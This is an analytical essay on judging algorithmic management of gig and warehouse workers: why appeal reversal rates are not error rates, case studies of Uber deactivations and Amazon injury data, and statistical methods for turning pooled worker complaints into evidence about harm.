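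Cities, drivers' organisations and campaign groups have supplied most of the numbers instead. Capital & Main obtained Chicago's records on more than 30,000 ride-hailing drivers whom platforms deactivated between January 2019 and July 2026. About 3.5 per cent of them regained access to the platforms, according to POWER Orlando's reprint of the investigation, *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026). An earlier records request by a journalism centre at DePaul University showed that, over five years, 3.7 per cent of drivers who lost their city ride-hailing licence had it reinstated, according to NBC Chicago's *Chicago Rideshare*.

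Both figures come from the same city's files, so their agreement adds little evidence. Neither measures how many drivers appealed, because a driver who lost an appeal and one who found other work without appealing both count as not reinstated.

Two organisations in New York give almost opposite accounts of how often drivers' appeals against deactivation succeed. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund surveyed drivers, including 154 who had appealed against deactivation by Uber, either directly or through the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' organisation. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* reports that 95 per cent of these 154 said their appeals had failed. The guild replied that its own process had reinstated more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90 per cent of the cases it opened, and suggested that some kind of fraud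 explained the survey responses.

The two organisations may have counted different appeals, since the survey included drivers who went straight to Uber and the guild counted only its own cases. This is more plausible than response bias. People who lose an appeal are probably keener to answer a survey about it, but they would have to be about 170 times as likely to answer as winners to turn a true failure rate of 10 per cent into 95 per cent. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports that Uber couldn't confirm the guild's figure and thought it might include drivers deactivated more than a year earlier. The guild said that drivers often lose their accounts "permanently" over problems such as a late vehicle inspection. A driver who then passes the inspection gets the account back, even though the original decision may have been correct.

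Other surveys also rely on workers' own accounts. *Driven Out By AI*, a report by the campaign group Action Center on Race and the Economy, surveyed 727 deactivated drivers across the United States and called the appeals process broken. Human Rights Watch's 2025 report *The Gig Trap* surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas and found that nearly half of those who had been deactivated were later cleared of wrongdoing. That is far above Chicago's 3.5 per cent, but the figure is based on a few dozen people at most, and researchers who look for workers with something to say about platforms may find more who were wrongly deactivated.

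### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform deactivates 1,000 drivers, 100 of them wrongly. If 40 per cent of the wrongly deactivated drivers and 10 per cent of the others appeal, the platform receives 40 + 90 = 130 appeals. If its reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the wrongful decisions that are appealed and 5 per cent of the rightful ones, then on average 32 + 4.5 = 36.5 drivers return. Reviewers therefore reverse 28 per cent of appealed decisions, nearly three times the 10 per cent error rate among all deactivations.

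Now suppose that only 10 per cent of wrongly deactivated workers appeal, perhaps because they have heard that appealing is pointless. The reversal rate falls to 12.5 per cent. The platform could present this as progress, although it still makes as many mistakes as before and now corrects only a quarter as many.

The table adds three other platforms. On all five, 10 per cent of the rightly deactivated appeal and the reviewers are equally good.

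| Wrongful deactivations per 1,000 | Share of the wrongly deactivated who appeal | Appeals | Drivers reinstated | Reversal rate | Reinstated, as a share of all deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 130 | 36.5 | 28% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 10% | 100 | 12.5 | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| 200 | 10% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 95% | 134 | 35.2 | 26% | 3.5% |
| 400 | 10% | 100 | 35 | 35% | 3.5% |

The platform in the third row makes twice as many mistakes as the one in the first but has a lower reversal rate. The last two rows match Chicago's figure of 3.5 per cent, although about 4 per cent of one platform's deactivations are mistakes, compared with about 40 per cent of the other's. We therefore can't tell from Chicago's figure how often the platforms there make mistakes.

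In general, the reversal rate is

R = [e·a₁·r₁ + (1 − e)·a₂·r₂] / [e·a₁ + (1 − e)·a₂]

where e is the error rate, a₁ and a₂ are the shares of wrongly and rightly deactivated drivers who appeal, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of those appeals that reviewers grant. A company that publishes only R leaves all five of these quantities unknown.

To estimate the error rate e directly, someone would have to reinvestigate a random sample of deactivations, including those that nobody appealed, without knowing the first result. If 20 out of 200 turned out to be wrong, the error rate would probably be between about 6 and 15 per cent. An audit of this size would give a better estimate of the error rate than many thousands of appeals.

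When few people appeal, the results of appeals cannot establish how many decisions were wrong. In 2023, American insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance scheme for older people, refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. According to the health research organisation KFF, patients or their doctors appealed against about 12 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers overturned about 82 per cent of those. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10 per cent, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to 98 per cent, if they were all wrong.

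### Refused appeals can be right

The example assumes reviewers miss one wrongful deactivation in five. Some real cases suggest they do miss errors, but nobody knows how often.

A Chicago television station took up several complaints in 2026. ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* describes a driver whose valid licence Uber had flagged. She phoned Uber about eight times, and the first three representatives told her that an AI system had flagged it. She then appealed through the app and lost. Days after the station asked about her case, Uber restored her account and paid her estimated earnings for the three months she had been locked out.

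More drivers then contacted the station, and ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) describes two of them. Moises Butron's new licence left out the middle initial on his old one because it wasn't on his birth certificate. Valorie Maloney's licence had her married name. Uber had removed both drivers for fraud, and reinstated them when the station sent it their documents. Uber also reviewed several other cases from the station and reinstated most of those drivers.

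These were case errors, since the licences were real. Their similarity suggests that a faulty rule, or faulty instructions to staff, treated an ordinary change of name as a sign of forgery. This fails by Uber's own standard, because the company wants to exclude impostors and gains nothing by excluding drivers who changed their names when they married.

Uber told the station that "detection systems" may flag a driver first, but said a human reviewer made the errors in these cases. Human error would explain one mistake better than several similar ones. If different reviewers keep misreading the same kind of licence, probably either the instructions need correcting or the reviewers are deferring to the software's flag.

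In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a challenge by drivers from Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff made such decisions. The appeal court disagreed about some of the drivers, because Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was much more than a formality, and it ordered the company to explain the decisions. The court faulted how Uber made the decisions and what it disclosed, but did not decide whether each driver had committed fraud, so the ruling can't be added to a count of case errors. A parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, concerned matters such as fraud scores and automatic pay deductions, not dismissal.

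Seattle offers another sign that companies correct some errors only when an outsider asks. Since January 2025, the city has required platforms to give workers notice of most deactivations, access to the records behind them and a way to challenge them. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, workers have 90 days to challenge a deactivation and can sue after the company's first reply, or after 14 days without one. Until June 2027, the office can investigate only whether a company followed the procedure, not whether it had a permissible reason for the deactivation.

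More than 30 workers got their accounts back "immediately" after Seattle's Office of Labor Standards opened an online complaint form, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. The review doesn't give the number of complaints, so 30 could be most of them or very few. The platforms may have recognised mistakes once a regulator drew attention to them, or they may have found it cheaper to give way than to argue. Since July 2025, they have had to send the city quarterly data, which could eventually provide the missing totals.

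### Successful appeals can be wrong

In Australia, drivers and couriers who think a platform deactivated them unfairly can apply to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. They filed 380 applications between February and December 2025, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Closing Loopholes* (2026), the draft of an independent review. By the end of that year the commission had dismissed 63, mostly because it had no power to hear them. By April 2026 it had ordered platforms to reactivate workers and restore lost pay in eight cases.

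Eight out of 380 is about 2 per cent, but most cases may never have reached a ruling. For ordinary employees, the Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025* records 4,841 new unfair dismissal claims in three months. In the same period, the commission found 33 dismissals unfair and 17 fair, and recorded 4,030 cases as settled without a decision. Employees therefore won about two-thirds of the rulings on fairness, but those wins equalled less than 1 per cent of the claims filed. Employers presumably settle many of the cases they expect to lose, which removes some of the clearest errors from the count.

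Cases that reach a ruling take a long time. The employees' cases took 110.5 days on average. Mohammad Hotak, an Uber driver, lost his account on 8 April 2025, applied to the Fair Work Commission on 24 April and got a decision on 23 September (*Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd*, 2025). Uber had meanwhile reactivated him and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The commission still found that Uber had no valid reason for the deactivation and ordered it to restore the lost pay, according to the commission's *Regulated Worker User Group Quarterly Update* (2025). If Uber's argument had succeeded, the case would have appeared in the statistics as a dismissed application.

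A driver who wins may still have done something wrong. In three of the eight Australian orders, the allegations included sexual harassment or assault, and the commission found the deactivations unfair because Uber couldn't produce enough evidence. Australian tribunals require stronger evidence for more serious allegations. A platform usually has only the passenger's complaint, and Uber objects that the commission sometimes gives a complaint no weight unless the passenger can be questioned.

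*Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) describes a driver whom three passengers accused, within four months, of speeding while using a phone. According to Uber's records, he was driving at 89 kilometres an hour in a 40 zone on one of those trips. He denied the allegations and pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips. The commission reinstated him in 2026, partly because the passengers hadn't testified and Uber hadn't supplied enough raw data to support its reading of his speed. The commissioner also found that Uber had told the driver too little about the complaints for him to answer them. Uber is appealing.

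The deactivation was a mistake by the commission's standard, but by Uber's it was a reasonable response to three similar complaints and a speed record. Uber wants the legal test to be only whether a platform had reasonable grounds for its belief, and the draft review found merit in that idea. Under such a test, the same decision could be correct even if the driver had never touched his phone.

Suppose 1,000 drivers each receive three complaints about dangerous driving, and 600 of them do drive dangerously. A platform that removes all 1,000 protects passengers from those 600 but wrongly removes the other 400. If those 400 appeal, they will reveal 400 errors in individual cases, but the platform may already have accepted such errors in order to protect passengers. The dispute is then about how many innocent drivers a platform may remove for each dangerous one, which no individual appeal can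 settle.

A third kind of reversal follows a change of policy. Joe Covington, one of the Chicago drivers, had been trying to get reinstated since 2022, when Uber decided that somebody had altered the dates on his vehicle inspection document. He said nobody had. Uber reinstated him because it had banned him "under previous policies", but it did not accept that it had been wrong about the document. His reinstatement therefore doesn't show whether the dates had been altered.

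### Checking complaints about pace against injury records

Warehouse workers have complained for years that the pace Amazon demands injures them. Unlike an appeal, this complaint isn't about a particular decision. It is easier to check, because American employers have to record serious injuries and report the totals to the federal government.

In a December 2024 report on Amazon, the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, compared workers' accounts with those records. The report found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that in each of the previous seven years, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other warehouses. The second gap is larger mainly because it excludes Amazon from the comparison group, while the industry average includes Amazon,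 which employs enough warehouse workers to raise it.

Amazon compiles its own injury records and has no reason to exaggerate them, so they are good evidence for workers' claims that its warehouses are unusually dangerous. They are weaker evidence that pace is the cause, because Amazon might have more new employees, heavier goods or more complete records than other firms.

The committee relied partly on Amazon's own research to identify the cause of the injuries. In 2020, an internal project called Soteria linked faster work to more injuries and recommended easing discipline over speed, but Amazon declined to do so. The company replied that a second team had reviewed the project's methods and found its conclusions invalid. It called the Senate report selective and outdated, and said that its rate of recordable injuries had fallen by 28 per cent since 2019. A falling rate is compatible with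 the workers' complaint, since Amazon's warehouses could have become safer while their pace still made them more dangerous than competitors' warehouses.

State inspectors in Washington had sided with the workers. Starting in 2021, they cited several Amazon warehouses for work that put employees at risk of back, shoulder and wrist injuries, and directly linked those injuries to Amazon's monitoring and discipline. Amazon contested the citations, and in 2024 an appeals judge found that the state hadn't proved its case. In December 2024, Amazon settled with the federal Labor Department over ergonomic hazards at ten warehouses, paying $145,000 and agreeing to company-wide measures. The settlement didn't establish what caused the injuries.

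The complaints therefore identified a real difference in injuries, but the workers' explanation for it is still disputed. Amazon could test that explanation with a trial that lowered targets at randomly chosen warehouses. If injuries fell there but not elsewhere, pace would be the likely cause. Somebody other than the warehouse managers should count the injuries, since managers who knew the trial's purpose might record fewer.

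Individual appeals would hardly ever reveal this problem. Suppose Amazon warns a picker for scanning 80 items an hour against a target of 100. A reviewer can check whether the scanner was working and whether somebody forgot to log an hour of training. If the record is correct, the warning stands, even if scanning 100 items an hour injures people. The target would then be wrong by the workers' standard, and in some places it might also be unlawful. Amazon would consider it wrong only if injuries cost the company more than the extra speed earned, or if it counts its workers' safety as an aim in itself.

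### What appeals against a bad rule look like

Reviewers normally check only whether the operator applied its rule correctly to one person, so appeals against a bad rule usually fail. An operator looking for misspecified objectives should therefore study the appeals it refuses at least as closely as those it grants.

Suppose the platform in the tower-block example makes 100,000 deliveries a month, 10,000 of them to tower blocks and the rest to houses. Couriers appeal against 60 lateness penalties in each group.

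| | Tower blocks | Houses |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Appeals against lateness penalties | 60 | 60 |
| Appeals per 10,000 deliveries | 60 | 6.7 |
| Appeals granted | 3 | 30 |
| Reversal rate | 5% | 50% |
| Usual reason given | "I had to wait for the lift" | Various, such as a restaurant that logged the meal as ready too early |

Couriers appeal penalties at tower blocks nine times as often per delivery as at houses, and they give the same reason again and again. Reviewers uphold these penalties because the records correctly show that the couriers were late. Neither side disputes the facts, which suggests that the deadline is wrong. A manager who looks only at the reversal rate will miss this and conclude that only the penalties at houses need work, because those are the ones reviewers reverse when they correct wrong records.

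This pattern can also mislead, because couriers may have learned from one another that the lift is a good excuse. The platform therefore still has to time some lifts. Appeals can also increase because appealing has become easier. Fair Work Commission (2026) describes a shift towards individual disputes and a growing share of applicants who represent themselves, neither of which shows that employers make more mistakes. Comparing buildings or rules within the same month is safer than comparing this year's total with last year's.

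A bad rule can also produce successful appeals if reviewers have enough discretion to make exceptions. They will grant the same exception repeatedly, as Uber eventually did for drivers whose names had changed, and the rule will keep producing new cases until somebody changes it. To notice this, an operator has to record which rule led to each decision, whether the worker disputes the facts or the rule, and why the reviewer granted or refused the appeal. If it records only "upheld" or "reversed", it loses what the reviewer learned about the rule.

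One appeal rarely shows whether an error is isolated or comes from a faulty rule. Gregory Hardin told Capital & Main that Uber flagged his account because he had logged in from a new phone, and deactivated him two weeks after he bought it. He sent a long appeal and several emails, but Uber didn't change its decision. If he is right about the reason, Uber could have misread a single login, or it could have a rule that wrongly treats a new phone as a sign of account sharing. Uber could find out which by counting how many drivers it deactivates in the weeks after they change phones, and how many of those drivers were the only person using the account.

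## Can individual reports be turned into trustworthy evidence about a system?

Somebody has to pool many reports to find out whether a penalty reflects one mistake or a bad rule. Pooled reports are hard to interpret because the reporting rate (the share of harmed people who report) differs widely between groups and tends to be low where people have a lot to lose. The places with the most reports therefore may not have the most harm.

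### How closely complaints follow harm

Labour inspectors have relied on complaints for decades. According to *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020), complaints led to 78 per cent of the inspections by the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division in 2004. The paper also cites Weil and Pyles (2005), who found that violations of labour standards predicted very little of the variation in complaint rates. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers the federal laws on wages and workplace safety, likewise reports that compliance explains only a small part of complaint activity.

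Surveys show how much the agencies miss. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed retail and food service workers and found that 38 per cent had experienced a violation. Of the workers who had experienced one, 26.5 per cent had complained, mostly to management, and 1.4 per cent, or about one in 70, had gone to a state or federal agency.

*Compliance and the Complaint Gap* (Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 980 workers at 98 large service firms in California. The Shift Project (2024), the research group that ran the survey, reports that more than 90 per cent of hourly workers had experienced at least one violation in the past year and more than 40 per cent had experienced a serious one. Few had come forward, and many feared retaliation. The violation rate may be so much higher than in the other survey partly because California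 law requires more of employers.

Complaints still carry some information. Grittner and Johnson found that complaints to OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, came more often, on average, from places and industries that had had more serious injuries the year before. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis in which complaints about a nursing home predicted its performance at later inspections.

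Where Hispanic workers made up a larger share of the workforce, however, there were more injuries but fewer complaints. Many of these workers were immigrants or lived with people who could be deported, so they had reason to avoid any government agency. In 2005, immigration agents in North Carolina posed as OSHA officials, called construction workers to a mandatory safety meeting and arrested those without papers. Complaints then fell sharply at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers and stayed almost flat elsewhere.

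A later policy allowed a better test. Between 2008 and 2013, American counties joined the Secure Communities programme, which gave immigration authorities the fingerprints of people arrested for other reasons. Grittner and Johnson compared complaints before and after each county joined, in industries with many and few Hispanic workers. They estimate that the programme cut complaints by at least 18 per cent at workplaces where everyone was Hispanic, compared with workplaces that had no Hispanic workers, and that injuries rose by at least 16 per cent on the same comparison.

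The rise in injuries matters as much as the fall in complaints. In a later version of the paper, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson (2021) conclude that employers probably spent less on safety once they knew that workers were less likely to complain. Fear therefore probably added to the harm as well as hiding it. A regulator who took the fall in complaints as good news would have thought safety was improving when it was getting worse.

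The 2020 draft found no effect on complaints or injuries where a union represented the workers. LHSFNA's *Immigration Enforcement Threatens Worker Safety & Health*, from a construction union's health and safety fund, makes a more cautious claim, that reporting barely dropped and injuries rose much less in unionized workplaces. Unions can file complaints without naming the worker, which may explain much of the difference between union and non-union workplaces.

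### When more reports are a good sign

Data from companies' internal hotlines also suggest that more reports don't necessarily mean more problems. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. Firms with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits.

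The association is modest. Stubben and Welch describe results from an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Firms with hotline use one standard deviation higher had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 6.9 per cent fewer over three years. Their settlement costs over three years were 20.4 per cent lower.

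Stubben and Welch think reports let managers fix problems before they reach court. Alternatively, well-run firms may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. Stubben and Welch also found that companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less, which fits either explanation. Either way, few reports are poor evidence that a company is healthy. About 8 per cent of the reports concerned workplace safety and more than half concerned personnel matters such as harassment, so the results may not carry over to complaints about delivery deadlines or scan rates.

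### Silence and false reports

Fear is the best-documented reason workers don't report problems. Federal law forbids employers to punish workers for complaining to OSHA, but Grittner and Johnson describe enforcement of that protection as practically non-existent. A Mexican immigrant worker told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that if employers used immigration status as a threat, "obviously, nobody would report anything." Couriers risk losing their accounts instead, and if they believe that complaining affects which orders they get, the platform doesn't need to threaten them.

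Some people keep quiet because they don't know anything is wrong. A courier who sees only their own orders, for example, can't report that the software sends better-paid ones to other couriers.

Surveys also miss workers who have already left. Suppose 100 couriers join a platform, and 40 of them work in an area full of tower blocks, where the deadlines are impossible to meet. Half of those 40 quit within a month and everyone else stays. A survey of the remaining 80 will find 20 with impossible deadlines, or 25 per cent instead of 40. The figure will fall further as more of them quit, even though the deadlines stay the same.

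Reports can also be false. Stubben and Welch mention employees who expect dismissal and file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection as whistleblowers. Dai and colleagues worry about people gaming a reporting system and about review bombing, in which a crowd floods a website with hostile reviews. But coordinated reports aren't necessarily false. If a union asks its members to report every long wait for a lift, the number of reports will jump. All of them may be true, but the jump wouldn't show that the lifts had become slower.

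It is hard to predict which groups will report too little. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that people in poor and minority neighbourhoods complain less about street conditions. Research on complaints to the US consumer finance regulator found similar biases, yet early complaints to the regulator seemed to come more often from minority neighbourhoods. Anyone who pools reports therefore needs a method that allows for differences in reporting without requiring their exact size.

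### Comparing shares

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* offers one way to turn individual reports into evidence about a system. It starts with a reference population, meaning everyone or everything a report could have been about. For couriers, this could be all the deliveries in a month. The platform divides these into groups, such as building types, and calculates each group's share of the total. The groups can overlap, and they needn't be demographic. For example, a platform could group deliveries by the software version that set the deadline.

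It then compares each group's share of deliveries with its share of reports. If tower blocks account for 20 per cent of deliveries and 45 per cent of reports, they appear among the reports 2.25 times as often as expected.

With only a few reports, that could be chance. The platform also wants to check the figures after every report, so that it can act early, and to do so for many building types. Both increase the risk of a false alarm, because an ordinary test with a 5 per cent error rate can go wrong at every check, and 20 building types mean 20 times as many checks.

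One of the two tests in the paper works like a series of bets. Suppose the platform wants to know whether tower blocks account for more than 30 per cent of reports in the long run, which is 1.5 times their share of deliveries. It starts with an imaginary dollar. Each report about a tower block multiplies the money by 1.35, and each report about another building multiplies it by 0.85. If the true share is exactly 30 per cent, the average multiplier is

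0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1

so the money has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches $400 is then at most 1 in 400, however often the platform looks. If the platform runs a bet of this kind for each of 20 building types and raises an alarm only at $400, the chance of any false alarm is at most 20 in 400, or 5 per cent. Statisticians call this allowance for many comparisons a Bonferroni correction.

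If the true share is 45 per cent, the money should reach $400 after about 130 reports. With only one building type to check, $20 would be enough, which takes about 66 reports. Correcting for 20 types therefore roughly doubles the number of reports needed. The full method also adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive.

The basic version treats reports as independent, and a group chat can easily break that assumption. Twenty reports in a row about tower blocks would turn $1 into $404 and set off the alarm, even if one angry message had prompted them all. The platform could count only one report per courier per building, but that wouldn't help if 20 different couriers responded to the same message.

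### From extra reports to extra harm

So far the test shows only that a group is over-represented among reports. It may suffer more harm, or its members may simply report more. To separate the two, the method uses the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of harms:

ρ = P(report) / P(harm)

Let ρ_G be the same ratio within group G. Unlike the reporting rate, ρ_G includes false reports, so a group can have a high ratio because its members are outspoken or because they make things up.

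The quantity of interest is the relative risk, which compares the rate of harm in the group with the average rate:

RR = P(harm | G) / P(harm)

By the definition of the ratio, the harm rate in the group equals P(report | G) / ρ_G, and the average harm rate equals P(report) / ρ. Dividing the first by the second gives

RR = [P(report | G) / P(report)] × [ρ / ρ_G]

Bayes' rule turns the first bracket into P(G | report) / P(G), which is the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population. For the tower blocks that is 2.25. The relative risk is therefore the over-representation divided by the over-reporting, ρ_G / ρ. If the over-representation is at least β and the over-reporting is at most b, then

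RR ≥ β / b

If couriers at tower blocks file at most 1.5 times as many reports per harm as couriers in general, the harm rate there is at least 2.25 / 1.5 = 1.5 times the average.

To see what the assumption does, suppose the platform makes 10,000 deliveries, 2,000 of them to tower blocks. No courier could honestly meet the deadlines on 1,000 of the 10,000 deliveries, and each of those counts as a harm. Couriers file 200 reports, one for every five harms, and 90 of the reports are about tower blocks. The platform can count the reports and the deliveries but not the harms.

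| Reports per harm at tower blocks, relative to the average | Harms behind the 90 reports | Harm rate at tower blocks | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no over-reporting) | 450 | 22.5% | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 15% | 1.5 |
| 2.25 | 200 | 10% | 1 |
| 3 | 150 | 7.5% | 0.75 |

All four rows produce the same reports. If the platform assumes that tower blocks over-report by a factor of at most 1.5 and the true factor is 3, it will conclude that they have at least 50 per cent more harm than average when they have 25 per cent less.

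Differences of that size occur. Weil and colleagues found that union membership is associated with an eightfold increase in complaints to government. If a tenth of workers belonged to unions and filed eight times as many complaints per violation as the rest, their ratio would be 4.7 times the average. An agency that assumed a limit of 1.5 would send its inspectors to unionised workplaces whether or not conditions there were worse.

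The number of reports also limits the bound, because β has to be calculated from a share that the test has established. The first 130 or so reports establish only that tower blocks account for more than 30 per cent. β is then 1.5 and the bound is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1, so the harm is at least average. It takes about 1,200 reports to establish a share of 40 per cent, which would mean the harm is at least a third above average. The platform can run these stricter tests on reports it already has.

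The bound works in only one direction, so a group that the test doesn't flag may still be in danger. Suppose tower blocks had twice the average harm, but couriers there were so afraid that they filed 0.4 times as many reports per harm. Tower blocks would then account for 16 per cent of reports, less than their share of deliveries, and the test would never flag them. The Hispanic workers in Grittner and Johnson's study were in roughly this position.

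Relative risk also can't detect a harm that affects everyone equally. If the deadlines were too short at every building, no building type would stand out. The same paper gives a second formula for a group's absolute rate of harm, but it requires separate assumptions about true and false reports:

P(harm | G) ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

Here t is the rate at which people in the group report a real harm, and f is the rate at which they report when there was none, each divided by the average reporting rate for all deliveries. In the example, couriers report 2 per cent of deliveries overall. If couriers at tower blocks report 12 per cent of impossible deadlines and 2 per cent of fair ones, t is 6, f is 1 and the harm rate is at least 1.25 / 5, or 25 per cent. The platform can use this formula to detect a deadline that is bad everywhere, but to do so it has to know much more about how couriers behave.

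### Vaccines and mortgages

The researchers tried the method on two real datasets, neither involving managed workers. The first came from the American database of suspected vaccine side effects, which accepts reports from patients and requires them from manufacturers and health workers. Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, among young men. The researchers ran the test on the actual sequence of myocarditis reports in 2021, with 29 groups defined by age and sex.

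The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The studies that confirmed young men as the worst-affected group came later. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, whereas in early 2021 the database's managers would first have had to learn of it from doctors' case reports. Medical staff reporting a diagnosis are also probably more reliable than couriers complaining about a deadline.

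The harder test used about 183,000 mortgage applications to three large American lenders in 2019. The researchers counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them. In one version the financially healthiest of the refused applicants were the most likely to report, in another everyone reported, and in a third the least financially healthy reported most.

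With a low threshold of 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of about 640 reports in the first version and 400 in the third. In all three versions, the group it flagged first had a true relative risk of at least 1.65. Raising the threshold to 1.8 increased the wait to between 4,600 and 16,400 reports. The alarm came sooner when reports were a worse guide to harm, so an operator shouldn't treat a quick alarm as strong evidence of harm.

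The third version also shows the bound failing. One group filed 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average. With a threshold of 1.6, an analyst who assumed over-reporting of at most a third would expect any flagged group to have at least 1.2 times the average harm, but a faster, approximate test flagged groups whose true relative risk averaged only 1.05. That result looks like an outlier, because the same test did much better with slightly lower and higher thresholds, and the betting test's groups averaged 1.71 under the same conditions. But an analyst with only the reports couldn't have known whether they had this result or one of the better ones.

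### Who should collect the reports

Aggregated individual reporting, the system Dai and colleagues propose, needs an administrator. The choice of administrator affects who will report and what can happen next.

| Administrator | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knows the reference population and the date of every software change, and can change the rule | Can ignore or hide the result, and workers may fear it |
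| Client firm that licenses the software | Sees how the software works locally, and can change how it uses it or press the developer | Is often the workers' own employer |
| Regulator | Can investigate and may be able to demand records | Has few staff, and some workers fear any government agency |
| Union | Has members' trust, and can bargain or publicise the result | Usually lacks the operator's totals, and wants better terms for its members |

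As an example of the client firm, Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' comments on software that writes up medical appointments. The hospital system doesn't own the software, but it can warn its staff about typical errors and report them to the developer. The clinicians use this software as a tool. A warehouse that licensed a system to set its pickers' targets would have the same influence over the developer, but its pickers would be reporting problems to the company that disciplines them.

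Even a regulator may collect reports without pooling them. The US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaint database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from such patterns. The vaccine database, by contrast, exists to detect unusually frequent side effects. A platform that answers every courier individually would be handling reports as the finance regulator does.

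A union may know that 45 per cent of its members' complaints concern tower blocks, but it can't tell whether tower blocks are over-represented without knowing what share of deliveries go there. If the operator published that figure every month, the union could check this without seeing any other company records.

No matter who runs the system, the person who checks the reports shouldn't depend on the operator for payment. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they inspected. They also cite evidence that car owners who can choose their inspectors pick lenient ones.

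### Audits run by workers

Some workers have collected records themselves instead of using the reporting system. Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, changed how it calculated pay in 2020. Willy Solis, a Shipt worker, set up a tool with the labour group Coworker.org and the researcher Dana Calacci that read screenshots of workers' pay records. More than 200 workers texted in over 5,600 screenshots. About four in ten of the workers in the data were earning substantially less than before.

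FairFare gathers trip records from ride-hailing drivers to estimate how much of each fare the platform keeps. Its developers worked with a drivers' union in Colorado and collected records of more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. Dai and colleagues write that its statistics helped drivers organise and directly affected legislation.

Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit, uses data protection law to request drivers' records from the platforms. It has complained that companies often return incomplete data. In 2025, researchers at Oxford who worked with drivers and union organisers published an analysis of 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' pay fell, the company's share rose and drivers spent longer waiting for jobs.

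These audits avoid part of the problem with complaints. A driver who hands over every trip can't select only the bad ones, and the records can reveal losses that the driver hadn't noticed. But workers still choose whether to take part, and those who suspect a pay cut have more reason to, so the Shipt figure doesn't show that four in ten of all Shipt workers lost money. Similarly, FairFare's 76,000 trips can describe 45 drivers' earnings very precisely without being representative of what other drivers earn.

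Comparing the same people before and after a change helps, because it doesn't matter whether they were typical to begin with. The comparison shows that these workers' pay fell, but not that the new formula caused the fall, since demand or the number of drivers may have changed at the same time.

Outside audits are also fragile. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers studying its advertising with volunteers' data, and that Instagram threatened a German group with legal action. Money is another difficulty. Dai and colleagues note that the UberCheats browser extension no longer exists, and that FairFare grew out of an earlier project whose data may never have been used.

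### Checks that raise trust

The easiest way to check reports is to investigate a random sample of them. Suppose couriers file 200 reports about impossible deadlines, and somebody independent picks 50 at random and times the journeys. If 40 of the 50 prove correct, about 80 per cent of all the reports are probably true, give or take ten percentage points. The sample has to be random because an operator that chose the cases could pick the weakest, and a union could pick the strongest.

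This reveals false reports but not problems that nobody reported. To find those, the investigator also has to check a random sample of unreported deliveries, as with deactivations that nobody appealed. This needs no assumption about over-reporting, but it takes a lot of work. If 30 out of 200 tower-block deliveries and 17 out of 200 others had impossible deadlines, the true relative risk could be anywhere from about 1 to 3. Reports are useful here because they indicate where a larger sample would be worth the money.

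Surveys can find people who stayed silent. The Shift Project's *Compliance and the Complaint Gap* asked workers about their pay, hours, leave and breaks, and the researchers compared the answers with the law, so workers didn't need to know that an employer had broken a rule. A platform's couriers could similarly say how long they waited for a lift and whether they told anyone. Suppose two areas each produce 30 true reports, but a survey finds that 10 per cent of harmed couriers report in the first and 50 per cent in the second. The first area then has about 300 harms and the second about 60.

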